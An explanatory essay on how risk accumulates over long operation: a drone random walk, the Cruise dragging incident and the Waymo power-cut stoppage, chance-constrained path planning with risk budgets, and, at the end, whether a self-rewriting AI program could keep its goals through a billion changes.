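They compared this rule with three based only on the next moment. The test system had to stay above 1, started at 3 and always took the riskiest action its rule allowed. The long-term rule kept the average of F close to 90%, and the other three did not. In a second test, the controls stopped working at or below 1.5, and the system then drifted down into the unsafe region. Because 1.5 is a safe position, the three short-term rules don't move the system away from it in time. The average of F fell to zero under those rules, compared with about 80% under the long-term rule. The long-term rule still missed the 90% target, perhaps because the theorem assumes smooth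 behaviour and this system changes abruptly at 1.5.

The long-term rule cannot keep the drone safe forever either. Its guarantee assumes that a permitted action is always available. If leaving the region means a crash, keeping F at 90% on average at all times would give the drone a 90% chance of surviving forever. Such a chance is impossible with Gaussian gusts, limited thrust and a bounded region, so at some point the controller must have no permitted action.

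### A drone that can keep climbing

In an unbounded region, a system can have a good chance of surviving forever without any invariant set. Suppose another drone only has to avoid the ground and may climb as high as it likes. Each second it rises 1 m with probability p = 0.6 or sinks 1 m with probability q = 0.4. The drone crashes if it reaches height zero, just as the gambler in the classic version of this problem is ruined when his money runs out. It can crash from any height, because a drone at n metres could sink n times in a row, so no set of heights above the ground is invariant.

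Let r be the chance that the drone ever gets 1 m below its present height. This is the same at every height, and a crash from n metres requires n such descents, so its probability is r^n. The drone either sinks at once, with probability q, or rises and then has to descend 2 m. So

r = q + p r²

which has two solutions, r = 1 and r = q/p. To decide between them, give height n the score (q/p)^n. It equals 1 on the ground, and its expected value after one step is

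p(q/p)^(n+1) + q(q/p)^(n−1) = (q + p)(q/p)^n = (q/p)^n

The expected score never rises, so c = 0 and the chance of ever crashing from n metres is at most (q/p)^n. With n = 1, this means r is at most q/p. Since q/p is less than 1 here, r must be q/p, and the chance of ever crashing from n metres is exactly (q/p)^n. For a drone that starts at 10 m, this is (2/3)^10, or about 1.7%.

The drone can avoid crashing forever because it tends to climb away from danger, gaining 0.2 m per second on average. Each extra metre cuts its chance of ever crashing by a third. The risk has no positive lower bound, and the hazards shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. A program that rewrites itself might survive in a similar way if its risk shrinks with every step. The score keeps falling as the drone climbs and never reaches a lowest value, so the argument against supermartingales in bounded regions does not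 apply. Unlimited height alone would not be enough, because if p were one half or less, the equation would have no solution below 1 and a crash would be certain.

Any ceiling, however high, also makes a crash certain. Suppose the drone starts at 10 m and stays where it is whenever it would rise through the ceiling. On average, it crashes after about 14 hours with a 20 m ceiling and after about 300 years with a 50 m ceiling. With no ceiling, it has a 98.3% chance of never crashing.

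## Driverless taxis: whether stopping is a safe state

A driverless taxi can stop and wait when something goes wrong, but stopping isn't always safe. If it were, the taxi would always have a safe state close by, unlike a drone in gusty wind. Companies that run driverless taxis rely on the car to stop itself so that people can deal with the problem. Two events in San Francisco show different ways in which a stop can fail to be safe.

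### The minimal risk condition

Engineers call such a stop a minimal risk condition. The term comes from J3016, the engineering body SAE International's vocabulary for driving automation. *Minimal risk condition* (2023), a glossary entry from the British standards body BSI, defines it as a stable, stopped condition to which a driver or an automated system brings the vehicle to reduce the risk of a collision or other loss when the trip cannot continue. A mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system or conditions the system wasn't designed for might end the trip. An earlier version of J3016, quoted in the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), requires only "a condition" that reduces the risk of a crash, without mentioning stopping.

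The term "minimal risk condition" suggests more safety than its definition requires. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense. SAE International's *J3016* (2021) is meant to be descriptive rather than normative, so it names a kind of stop without certifying that the stop is safe. A car stopped on a wide shoulder with its hazard lights on has clearly reached a minimal risk condition. Stanford CIS (2022), a research centre at Stanford's law school, explains that it is less clear whether a car stopped in a traffic lane has.

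Where a car can stop also depends on what still works, and more serious faults leave it with worse places to stop. Cruise (2024), a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis, ranked faults on a five-step scale in documents it filed with a California regulator. A car with the mildest fault can finish its shift. At the second step, it finishes its trip and returns for repair. At the third, it pulls over to the side of the road, and at the fourth, it slows gradually while avoiding places such as intersections. At the fifth, it has lost its main driving system entirely and stops quickly in its lane.

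A stop can serve as a safe state only if it meets three requirements. The car must be able to reach it with little risk, the car and the people around it must then stay safe, and both conditions must hold even when many cars stop at once. The patrol robot illustrated the first two, since it could miss the charger and fall, and the charger could catch fire. The third cannot arise in a model with a single robot. A model of a taxi fleet has to include the positions of the other cars in its state.

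### A car that stopped and then moved again

On the evening of 2 October 2023, the driver of a Nissan hit a pedestrian in a crosswalk in downtown San Francisco and drove off. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, which had no one inside. The documents that Cruise filed include an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which reconstructed what happened next:

| Seconds after the Cruise car hit her | Event |
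|---|---|
| 0 | The car is travelling at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | It moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 | Mismatched wheel rotations put the car in a degraded state, which triggers a stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

During the second movement, the car dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It could have kept driving for up to 100 feet to find a place to pull over.

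Two errors caused this movement. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after hitting a person head-on, but to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact. Just before the collision, the relevant laser sensors could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg, and the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. Even then, the car should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software searched for another place to stop. The system's design was inadequate for the situation, but Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed.

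This event did not meet the requirement that a safe stop be reachable without much risk. The car had already stopped, and it did the additional harm by trying to reach a safer place. Staying still would have left the pedestrian under the car, but when the emergency crew arrived, they asked Cruise's remote staff to keep it in place while they freed her. Koopman notes that the remote staff had connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. He argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for such help before it moves.

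On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging. Cruise then paused driverless operations everywhere, recalled the driving systems of 950 cars and later cut 24% of its staff. According to the recall notice, the new software would have kept the car stationary in the same situation.

Most of this account comes from investigators whom Cruise hired. Smith (2024) notes that the law firm that wrote the main report had both Cruise and General Motors as clients, and Exponent relied on data from Cruise. Koopman advises readers to assume that the reports present the company as favourably as possible. This leaves room for doubt about how avoidable the first impact was, but less about the second movement, since Cruise had nothing to gain by exaggerating it.

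### A power cut that stopped many cars at once

On 20 December 2025 a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of trips. The power cut affected 130,000 customers at one point, and videos showed several of the taxis standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing (Mijares Torres, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, Bloomberg, 2025).

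Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation before crossing. That day they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and a spike in requests created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion. Waymo then paused its service, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Its account doesn't include how many cars got stuck or how long they waited.

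A backlog like this can grow quickly. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If 10 arrive each minute, the cars hardly wait, but if 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request will take five minutes to be answered. Waymo says that it introduced these checks during its early deployment and that they worked well in smaller power cuts.

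Stopping was not a safe state during the power cut, because many cars stopped at once. One taxi that waits ten seconds at a dark junction does no harm, but a large number waiting for minutes can block a city's streets. Stanford CIS observes that some driverless taxis were blocking others, so clearing the street could require moving particular cars first. That is difficult for a company whose systems treat each car as independent. Assuming independence would also mislead anyone calculating the risk, because a single power cut made many cars stop together.

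Waymo describes congestion and mentions no crashes or injuries, so on this evidence the event was mainly a service failure. Cars that block a street can still endanger people by delaying a fire engine or an ambulance. Waymo gives this risk as one reason for pausing its service.

### A fleet's mileage as its horizon

Even a perfectly safe stop is rarely an absorbing state, because a stopped taxi normally goes back to work after someone confirms its next move or repairs the fault. Each new trip exposes it to risk again, so the risk keeps adding up. Only permanent retirement is an absorbing state for the taxi, as the charger was for the patrol robot. For a company with many cars, the relevant horizon is the total distance its fleet drives.

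On its safety page, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. It also reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 94.8%. Together these figures imply that humans would have had about 58 such crashes and that Waymo's cars had three. The company drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to an announcement quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). At exactly 4 million, it covers 208 million miles a year. If crash rates stay the same, this gives:

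| Type of crash | Waymo's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Expected Waymo crashes per year | Chance of a week without one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.011 | 0.21 | 2.3 | 96% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 60 | 31% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 139 | 7% |

The types overlap, since a crash that causes a serious injury also appears in the last row. Less than 2% of the injury crashes caused a serious injury, so although an injury of some kind is close to certain in any given week, a serious one happens about every five months on average. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with other vehicles or objects, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mph.

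On a five-mile trip, the chance of a serious crash is about one in 18 million. But the fleet drives the equivalent of about 42 million such trips a year, so the chance of at least one serious crash in a year is about 90%. The chance of the fleet repeating its first 271.3 million miles without a serious crash is about 5%.

These serious-crash estimates are rough because they rest on just three events. The true rate could plausibly be between a fifth of the estimate and three times the estimate, which puts the chance of a serious crash within a year between 38% and almost 100%. The absence of serious crashes in a single city is even weaker evidence. CleanTechnica quotes Waymo as saying that a typical driver would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the distance its cars had covered in Atlanta, where they had none. Drivers no safer than average would have had about a 30% chance of also having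 none over that distance.

Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its figures measure how often its cars are in crashes, not how often they cause them. It also pools all versions of its software, so the current version's crash rate could be lower or higher than the average.

Human drivers would have about 44 serious crashes a year over the same distance. A fleet can therefore be almost certain to have a serious crash eventually and still be much safer than the drivers it replaces. Koopman says that another major accident involving a driverless car is inevitable, and that it should not by itself end the technology's development.

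### When stopping is riskier than going on

The two San Francisco events seem to call for opposite remedies. The Cruise car should have stayed where it was until a person had looked, but Waymo's cars blocked the streets while waiting for people. Cruise's cars had also often blocked traffic before the crash, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have led the company to design cars that cleared the lane as quickly as possible.

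A car should stop when stopping is less risky than going on, and the risk of stopping rises with the length of the wait. Suppose that crossing a dark junction without a check carries a one-in-a-million chance of a serious injury, that a check removes this risk, and that each minute of waiting in the road carries a one-in-ten-million chance. Waiting one minute for a check is then a tenth as risky as crossing without one, but waiting more than ten minutes is riskier. With the backlog described above, crossing without a check would be safer once the queue had been growing for 20 minutes.

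This also explains how both remedies can be right. Collisions are rare and seldom involve many cars at once, so remote staff can usually respond immediately. Waiting for them does little harm, while moving off with a person under the car can be disastrous. Traffic lights go dark hundreds at a time, just when the staff are busiest. A company can therefore require its cars to wait for remote staff after every collision and still let most of them cross dark junctions on their own.

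Waymo has chosen to have its cars stop less. It is giving them information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce the backlog, but Waymo gives no figures for the risk of crossing without a check. The 7,000 crossings don't establish that risk, partly because some of them were made with the checks that Waymo now wants to use less. Even if none of the 7,000 led to a serious injury, the risk could still be as high as about one in 2,300 per crossing, at the 95% confidence level. It would take about 3 million crossings without a serious injury to show that the risk is below one in a million.

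Waymo's crash data offer limited evidence about how risky stopping is. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers did, but only 48% fewer in which the front of one vehicle hit the rear of another. These 88 front-to-rear crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Some may have happened because a taxi stopped where the driver behind did not expect it to, but the category also includes ordinary bumps in slow traffic, and the published counts don't separate the two.

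Other harms from stopping don't appear in the data. When Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, it leaves out crashes in which nothing touches its car. If two drivers collide while steering around a stopped taxi, or a patient dies because taxis delay an ambulance, Waymo's crash rate stays the same.

The risk of stopping also adds up over a fleet's mileage. If each car made an unplanned stop once every 1,000 miles, a fleet that drives 208 million miles a year would make 208,000 such stops. If each stop had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a serious injury, the fleet would have one such injury about every five years. At one in 100,000, it would have about two a year, nearly as many as the serious crashes expected from all causes at Waymo's current rate.

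## A vehicle that plans under a limit on total risk

An operator can set a limit on risk before a trip and have the vehicle plan within it. Suppose a delivery vehicle has to drive past ten obstacles, one per step, and its operator accepts at most a 1% chance of a collision over the whole trip. At each obstacle, the vehicle strays from its planned position by a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 cm. Passing farther from an obstacle lowers the risk but lengthens the trip, so the planning program looks for the quickest route that keeps the total risk within 1%.

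A requirement that a condition hold with at least a stated probability is a chance constraint. This one is a joint chance constraint, because it covers all N steps of the trip together:

P(no collision at any of the steps 1, …, N) ≥ 1 − D

D is the risk budget, here 1%. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, describe a planner that takes instructions of this kind. In their main example, a passenger wants a small automated aircraft to fly from Provincetown to Bedford by way of a scenic area. The passenger sets separate limits for an unfinished task and a safety violation, allowing a 1% chance that the aircraft misses one of these goals but only a 0.0001% chance that it enters a no-fly zone or a storm.

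### Turning a total into safety margins

To check the joint constraint exactly, the program would have to calculate the chance that ten related errors all stay within their limits. This requires an integral over ten variables, which is slow to compute even for a single route. Planners usually rely instead on Boole's inequality, which bounds the chance that at least one of several events happens by the sum of their separate chances. The program gives each step t an allowance δ(t) for the chance that its error exceeds the limit. If every step stays within its allowance and the allowances add up to at most D, the joint constraint holds, however the errors depend on each other.

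Each allowance then determines the minimum distance between the planned route and the obstacle. If the error follows a bell curve, this distance is z standard deviations, where z is chosen so that the error exceeds it with probability δ(t). With ten equal allowances of 0.1%, each distance is 3.09 standard deviations, or 31 cm. If there were only one obstacle and it received the whole 1%, the distance would be 2.33 standard deviations, or 23 cm.

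Boole's inequality can overstate the risk, especially when the errors are related. If the ten errors are independent and the route uses every allowance in full, the true chance of a collision is 0.996%, just under the bound of 1%. But if a badly calibrated sensor shifts the vehicle by the same amount at every obstacle, and all the obstacles are on the same side, a vehicle that would hit one would hit them all. The true chance is then only 0.1%, a tenth of the bound. Even so, a planner that accounted for the shared error could reduce its margins only from 31 cm to 23 cm, because even a large change in the allowed risk changes the margins only modestly. *An analytical safe approximation to joint chance-constrained programming with additive Gaussian noises* (Li, Kolmanovsky and Girard, 2019) partly corrects the overestimate by rewriting related errors as combinations of independent ones, whose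 probabilities can be multiplied instead of added. This method was less conservative than Boole's inequality in two control examples.

Some of the waste comes from counting too many constraints. A rectangular obstacle has four sides, so a planner that gives every side its own allowance at each of ten steps splits the 1% risk limit forty ways and needs a margin of 3.48 standard deviations. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour (2021), in *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees*, prove that one side per step is enough, because a vehicle beyond the line of any one side is clear of the obstacle.

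The margins are also reliable only if engineers know the distribution of the errors. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour consider the case where engineers estimate an obstacle's average position from measurements and treat the estimate as exact. The true risk then exceeds the allowance with probability one half, however many measurements they take, because the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. The excess can be small. After 100 measurements the estimate is typically off by a tenth of a standard deviation, which would raise a 0.1% risk to about 0.14%. Lefkopoulos and Kamgarpour widen the margins to cover this error. Assuming the wrong shape for the distribution can increase the risk more. With the heavier-tailed errors from the drone example, a margin of 3.09 standard deviations would leave a risk of about 0.5%.

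### Moving risk to where it is useful

Equal shares are wasteful when the obstacles differ. Suppose the quickest route clears eight of the ten obstacles by more than 50 cm anyway, and passes close to the other two at sharp corners. The eight distant obstacles hold 0.8% of the budget between them, but their combined risk is less than one in 400,000. In 2008 Ono and Williams published a method called iterative risk allocation that moves such unused risk to where the vehicle can benefit from it:

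1. Give every obstacle an equal share, and find the quickest route that respects the resulting margins.
2. Calculate the actual risk at each obstacle on that route. A constraint is inactive if the actual risk is well below its share, and active if the route uses up the share.
3. Lower each inactive share part of the way towards the actual risk.
4. Divide the freed risk among the active constraints.
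5. Plan again with the new shares, and repeat until there is no unused risk worth moving.

If step 3 moves each inactive share halfway to the actual risk, the vehicle's plan develops like this:

| Round | Share of each distant obstacle | Share of each corner | Margin at the corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1% | 0.1% | 30.9 cm |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.3% | 27.5 cm |
| 2 | 0.025% | 0.4% | 26.5 cm |
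| 3 | 0.0125% | 0.45% | 26.1 cm |
| Limit | Almost 0 | Almost 0.5% | 25.8 cm |

The shares total 1% throughout. No share drops below the actual risk on the old route, so that route is still allowed and the next round can't produce a slower one. But the method takes risk only from inactive constraints. If both corners use their full shares and a centimetre less clearance saves more time at one than at the other, a better division exists, but the method won't find it.

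The method also has to start from a route that satisfies every constraint. If one corner leaves room for a margin of only 28 cm, equal shares allow no route, even though the allocation after round 1 would allow one. Dai, Schaffert and colleagues (2018), in *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots*, had this problem with robot arms in cramped spaces. Their planner starts with a route that may break some constraints, and gives the unused risk to any broken constraints first.

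Ono and colleagues developed their planner in three stages. The first handles problems with no obstacles and a fixed timetable. The program can choose the route and the risk shares together because such problems are convex, so any locally best plan is also the best overall. Obstacles make the problem non-convex, because passing on the left and passing on the right are separate options with nothing in between. The second stage therefore searches through these options and discards groups of them that provably cannot beat the best plan found so far. The third stage searches over timetables in the same way. Ono and colleagues tested the planner in simulations of the passenger flight and of a cargo spacecraft approaching another craft in orbit.

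Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, recalculate the shares while the vehicle is moving. At every step, their program plans ten steps ahead with a total risk of 15%, choosing the shares together with one of 125 rules for correcting future errors. The two choices affect each other because a rule that corrects errors more strongly keeps the vehicle closer to its plan, so a given share requires a smaller margin. With one obstacle, their fastest method took 0.35 seconds per plan on average, while trying all 125 rules in turn took 224 seconds. The simulated vehicle moves in steps of 0.1 time units, so if these are seconds, even the fastest method is too slow to replan at every step.

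### How much Boole's inequality costs

*Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) measures what a planner loses by using Boole's inequality instead of the exact joint constraint. Its program penalizes only the first violation, computes the best policy for that penalty, and adjusts the penalty until the policy is exactly as safe as required, without splitting the allowed risk across steps. The older method, based on Boole's inequality, applies the penalty again for every step the system spends in violation.

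They compared the two on a simulated vehicle that moves for 20 steps under strong random disturbances and receives a penalty that grows with its distance from a target. In a second version, the area around the target is off limits. They also simulated a fishery whose managers want to catch as much as possible over 100 steps while keeping the stock above 13 units, a level below which it almost never recovers.

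| Test | Required chance of staying safe | Exact constraint | Boole's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 90% | Cost 7,260 | Cost 7,580 |
| Vehicle, target area off limits | 60% | Cost 4,122 | Cost 5,822 |
| Vehicle, target area off limits | 10% | Cost 1,522 | Cost 4,113 |
| Fishery | 75% | Catch 130.13 | Catch 121.69 |

In the fishery, a planner that measured its risk by Boole's sum would have found no permissible plan, so both methods used the exact safety calculation there.

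These gains would mostly disappear for the delivery vehicle. They are largest when the required safety is low, and Schmid and colleagues note that the loss from Boole's inequality goes to zero as the required safety approaches 100%. Part of the gain also comes from behaviour that few operators would want. Once the exact policy has broken the constraint, further violations don't count against it, so the vehicle drives on through the forbidden area and the fishery catches whatever fish remain. If a crash ends the trip, the delivery vehicle can't gain anything this way. The chances of the first crash happening at each step also add up to exactly the total risk, so a program that can calculate them doesn't overstate the risk.

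Schmid and colleagues also call the exact policies potentially "controversial" because a joint chance constraint limits only the average risk over many trips. They prove that a planner may need to choose randomly between two policies at the start to get the best result. A vehicle with a 1% risk budget could therefore run a 2% risk on half of its trips and no risk on the others.

### Longer trips and endless ones

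If the trip has N steps and equal shares, each share is D/N, which shrinks quickly as the trip gets longer. The margins grow much more slowly. A bell curve exceeds z standard deviations with probability at most exp(−z²/2), so a margin of √(2 ln(N/D)) standard deviations is always enough. With a budget of 1%, the exact margins are:

| Steps in the trip | Equal share | Margin in standard deviations | Margin for the delivery vehicle |
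|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 31 cm |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 43 cm |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 5.61 | 56 cm |
| 1,000,000,000 | 1 in 100 billion | 6.71 | 67 cm |

If errors follow a bell curve, a trip 100,000 times as long needs less than twice the margin. But with the drone's heavier-tailed errors, a million steps would require a margin of about 4.8 m instead of 56 cm.

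Now suppose the vehicle drives down the middle of a corridor with 60 cm of clearance on each side and takes one step per second. At the centre, its chance of touching a wall is about two in a billion per step. If a 1% risk budget is split equally among the steps, each share covers that risk for drives of up to about five million steps, or 59 days.

Equal shares require the operator to decide in advance when the trip ends. For a trip without an end, the operator could use allowances that shrink over time, such as

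δ(t) = 6D/(π²t²)

Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, these allowances add up to exactly D over an infinite trip. With D = 1%, the first step gets 0.61%, the tenth 0.006% and the hundredth 0.00006%. The required margins grow very slowly but without limit. In the corridor, the allowance falls below two in a billion after 1,755 steps, and from then on no position is safe enough. The endless schedule therefore fails after 29 minutes, while equal shares would have lasted 59 days. At 29 minutes, the schedule has allocated more than 99.9% of the budget, but a vehicle that stayed at the centre has run a total risk of only about 0.00035%.

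A schedule whose allowances shrink more slowly would last longer, but none can last forever in this corridor. Allowances with a finite total must approach zero, while unbounded errors keep the risk in any bounded region above a fixed minimum, as with the drone in gusty wind. Every step needs an allowance of at least two billionths, so by this accounting no schedule can last longer than the 59 days of equal shares. An endless schedule helps only if the actual risk can keep falling, for example because the corridor widens, the errors shrink or, more controversially, a program keeps making itself safer.

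### A fresh budget in every planning window

Vehicles rarely plan a whole trip at once, because they can't predict traffic that far ahead. In receding-horizon planning, a program plans a short window of steps, carries out the first, observes the result and plans a new window. Barbosa and Löfberg's program works this way and limits the risk of each new plan to 15%, but this doesn't limit the risk of the whole trip.

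*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car on a racetrack with two sharp curves. The car has a 10% chance of crashing on the first curve at 100 mph and a 10% chance on the second at 90 mph. At 70 mph, neither curve is a risk. The driver wants to go as fast as possible with at most a 10% chance of crashing overall, so the best plan is to take the first curve at 100 mph and the second at 70. But if the car survives the first curve, a program that replans with a new 10% limit will take the second at 90. Over both curves, the chance of a crash is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, or 19%, even though each plan was within the 10% limit.

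Longer trips can exceed the limit by more. Suppose the trip has T steps and a budget α, and each window of N steps gets its proportional share, αN/T. In the worst case, every plan uses its entire allowance on the first step and takes no risk afterwards. But the vehicle carries out only the first step before the program replans, so it never gets to the safe steps. Over T steps, the allowances used add up to αN, or N times the budget.

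If every window gets a fresh 1% and the trip has no end, the accumulated risk has no limit. With windows of ten steps, a vehicle that spreads each 1% evenly runs a constant risk of 0.1% per step, and one that always uses the full 1% on the next step runs ten times that. Both will almost surely collide eventually. A planner doesn't have to use its full 1%, and on an empty road it may run hardly any risk, but the per-window limit gives the operator no useful guarantee about the whole trip.

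Control engineers often limit the risk at each step for long-running systems. Schmid and colleagues explain that this approach is popular for infinite horizons because, under mild assumptions, the chance of staying safe forever is zero, so no plan could satisfy a joint constraint, which limits the total risk across all steps. A plan can satisfy a per-step limit, but the system will still eventually fail under those assumptions, and the limit doesn't make this explicit.

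### Keeping an account of risk

Huang and colleagues propose stating the accumulation openly. An interval risk bound requires that, for every time T within the period it covers,

P(collision by time T) ≤ ρ + rT

where ρ is a fixed part and r is a rate. A limit for a single task has r = 0, and a limit per million steps has ρ = 0. The drone's bound on its chance of leaving the safe region had the same form, but there the growth came from a calculation, whereas here the operator chooses it.

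The algorithm enforces the bound by keeping a balance of allowed risk, which starts at ρ and grows by r at every step. Before each move, the program looks for a plan whose estimated risk fits within the balance. When it makes a move, it subtracts the chance of a collision at the next step and the chance of a collision during an emergency stop from there. If no plan fits, the vehicle makes that emergency stop, whose risk the program has already subtracted, and waits until a plan fits again.

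The program never uses more risk than it has been allotted, so Boole's inequality suggests that the total risk by time T is at most ρ + rT. The full proof works backwards from the end of the trip. Suppose the bound holds from the next time a plan fits within the allowance. After the present move, the vehicle either continues or makes an emergency stop and continues later. In both cases, the remaining risk is at most the reduced allowance plus future additions. Adding back the two amounts just subtracted gives the bound for the present step.

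The guarantee holds only if a stopped vehicle counts as safe even when another vehicle runs into it, which is not always reasonable, as the case of the driverless taxis shows. It also assumes that the program correctly predicts what other vehicles will do. A vehicle with a rate of zero may use up its budget and then wait indefinitely to avoid a violation, leaving its task unfinished.

They tested the algorithm in a simulated yard for truck trailers, where the vehicle had to cross the path of another one turning left. The limit was 1% for the whole manoeuvre of up to 25 seconds. Each of four planners made 1,000 attempts:

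| Planner | Collisions in 1,000 attempts | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once and never replans | 7 | 24.68 |
| Replans with a fresh 1% each time | 1 | 24.18 |
| The same, with optimistic predictions | 15 | 23.87 |
| Keeps an account | 10 | 24.02 |

The planner with a fresh 1% was the safest here, even though its limit is the weakest in theory. The manoeuvre has only one risky moment, so the planner could not use its 1% twice, and its predictions were pessimistic because they ignored what the vehicle would learn along the way. The results don't show that only the optimistic planner breaks the limit. A planner with a true risk of exactly 1% would have 15 or more collisions about one time in twelve, and ten collisions are compatible with a true risk anywhere between about 0.5% and 1.8%. The main evidence that the account keeps the risk within 1% is the proof.

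In a harder test with two other vehicles and a limit of one in a million, none of the planners had a collision in 1,000 attempts, which is far too few to check such a limit. The planner with the account had 9.6% lower costs than the one with the fresh budget. Huang and colleagues also ran their planner on a real truck among virtual obstacles, with a fixed part of one in 100,000 and a rate of one in a million per step. The truck replanned 20 times a second. If the balance grew at every replan, as the algorithm prescribes, the permitted risk would pass 1% after about eight minutes and 100% after about 14 hours, at which point the guarantee would be meaningless.

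### Whether survived risk can be spent again

A racing driver who took a 10% risk of crashing on the first curve and got through safely might argue that this risk should not restrict the rest of the race. The second curve is exactly as dangerous as it would be if the driver had taken the first one slowly, and nothing the driver does now can change what happened earlier.

Whether a driver who has survived a risk can take the same risk again depends on when the limit applies. If the chance of a crash, judged at the start, must be at most 10%, the driver can't plan to take a 10% risk and then another after surviving the first, because that plan has a 19% chance of a crash. The limit allows only a small increase after survival. Under a limit D, a driver who has survived a risk a may next take a risk of up to (D − a)/(1 − a), because the second risk arises only if the car survives the first. If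 the limit is 10% and the first curve carried a 5% risk, the driver may next take a risk of about 5.3% instead of 5%. With a limit of 1%, the increase is negligible.

The vehicle can reuse risk that it planned to take but never took. Suppose a plan sets aside a 0.3% risk for passing an oncoming truck, and the truck turns off before they meet. The vehicle can then use that 0.3% elsewhere. The algorithm of Huang and colleagues allows this because it subtracts risk only for moves that the vehicle has made. However, it also subtracts risk for emergency stops at every move, and never restores it.

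If vehicles keep an account of the risk they have taken, two identical vehicles in the same place, with the same road ahead, may drive differently because one took more risk earlier. The exact method of Schmid and colleagues avoids this by fixing the penalty for a violation at the start of the trip. The best action then depends on the time, the vehicle's present state and whether a violation has already happened, but not on how much risk the vehicle has survived. On the racetrack, the driver could treat a crash as equivalent to losing 250 mph of speed. A 10% risk of crashing is then as bad as losing 25 mph, so it is worth taking for the extra 30 mph in the first curve but not for the extra 20 mph in the second. Surviving the first curve doesn't change this calculation, so the driver takes the second slowly.

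Ono and colleagues object that planners which simply penalise crashes can't guarantee a limit on risk, which is true when the penalty is a guess. Schmid and colleagues get a guarantee by adjusting the penalty until the whole policy meets the limit, but their program must work out the best action for every possible situation over the whole trip. They could do this for a vehicle on a grid of 50 by 50 positions with eight possible directions. A truck among other vehicles has far too many possible situations, so it has to replan as it goes, and keeping a running account of risk is then a practical way to keep the total within the limit.

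An account also doesn't determine how long the budget should last. Huang and colleagues chose the limit of one in a million per manoeuvre because it corresponds to roughly one collision per year of operation, about the rate of human drivers in trailer yards. The vehicle starts each manoeuvre with a full budget, so the risk it took in earlier manoeuvres isn't deducted. A year contains about 1.3 million periods of 25 seconds, so even this small budget adds up to about a collision a year. An operator who wanted at most a 1% chance of a collision in a year would have to cut the budget to about one in 126 million per manoeuvre. For a vehicle that passes one obstacle per manoeuvre, with errors that follow a bell curve, this would widen the margin from 4.75 to 5.65 standard deviations.

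## A program that rewrites itself: risk that shrinks with every step

The delivery vehicle could not keep reducing its risk because its position errors did not shrink. A program that rewrites its own code might be able to, since each version could be better than the last at checking the next change. In 2013, contributors to LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, debated whether such a program could change itself a billion times and still pursue the goals its designers gave it.

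Each change the program makes to itself is a step, and a violation is a change that corrupts the program's goals. The program is unlikely to repair such a change, because it evaluates every later change using the corrupted goals. A bug in the code that checks for bugs is hard to repair for a similar reason. People could step in, but we assume here that they don't or can't.

### A fresh risk at every change

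The debate began under *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (Yudkowsky, 2013), a post that introduces a paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky argues that each change should carry no significant "conditionally independent" risk of catastrophe, meaning a new chance of failure that remains whatever happened before. He had set the same target in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), where he called for guarantees that hold through a billion changes in a row.

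With a one-in-a-million risk of failure per change, a program has practically no chance of making a billion changes without failing. At one in a billion, it has a 37% chance. To keep the total risk at 1%, the risk per change would have to be about one in 100 billion.

The total looks very different if all the changes share a single risk. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the program's method of checking changes is unsound, and that the method never fails if it is sound:

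| Number of changes | Total risk, with a fresh 0.1% at each change | Total risk, with one shared 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1 billion | Practically 100% | 0.1% |

The last column explains Yudkowsky's interest in mathematical proof. Before each change, the program would have to prove that its new version will still pursue the original goals. If the axioms are true and the proof checker works, every theorem is true, however long its proof is. The axioms may still be false, but the program takes that risk once instead of a billion times.

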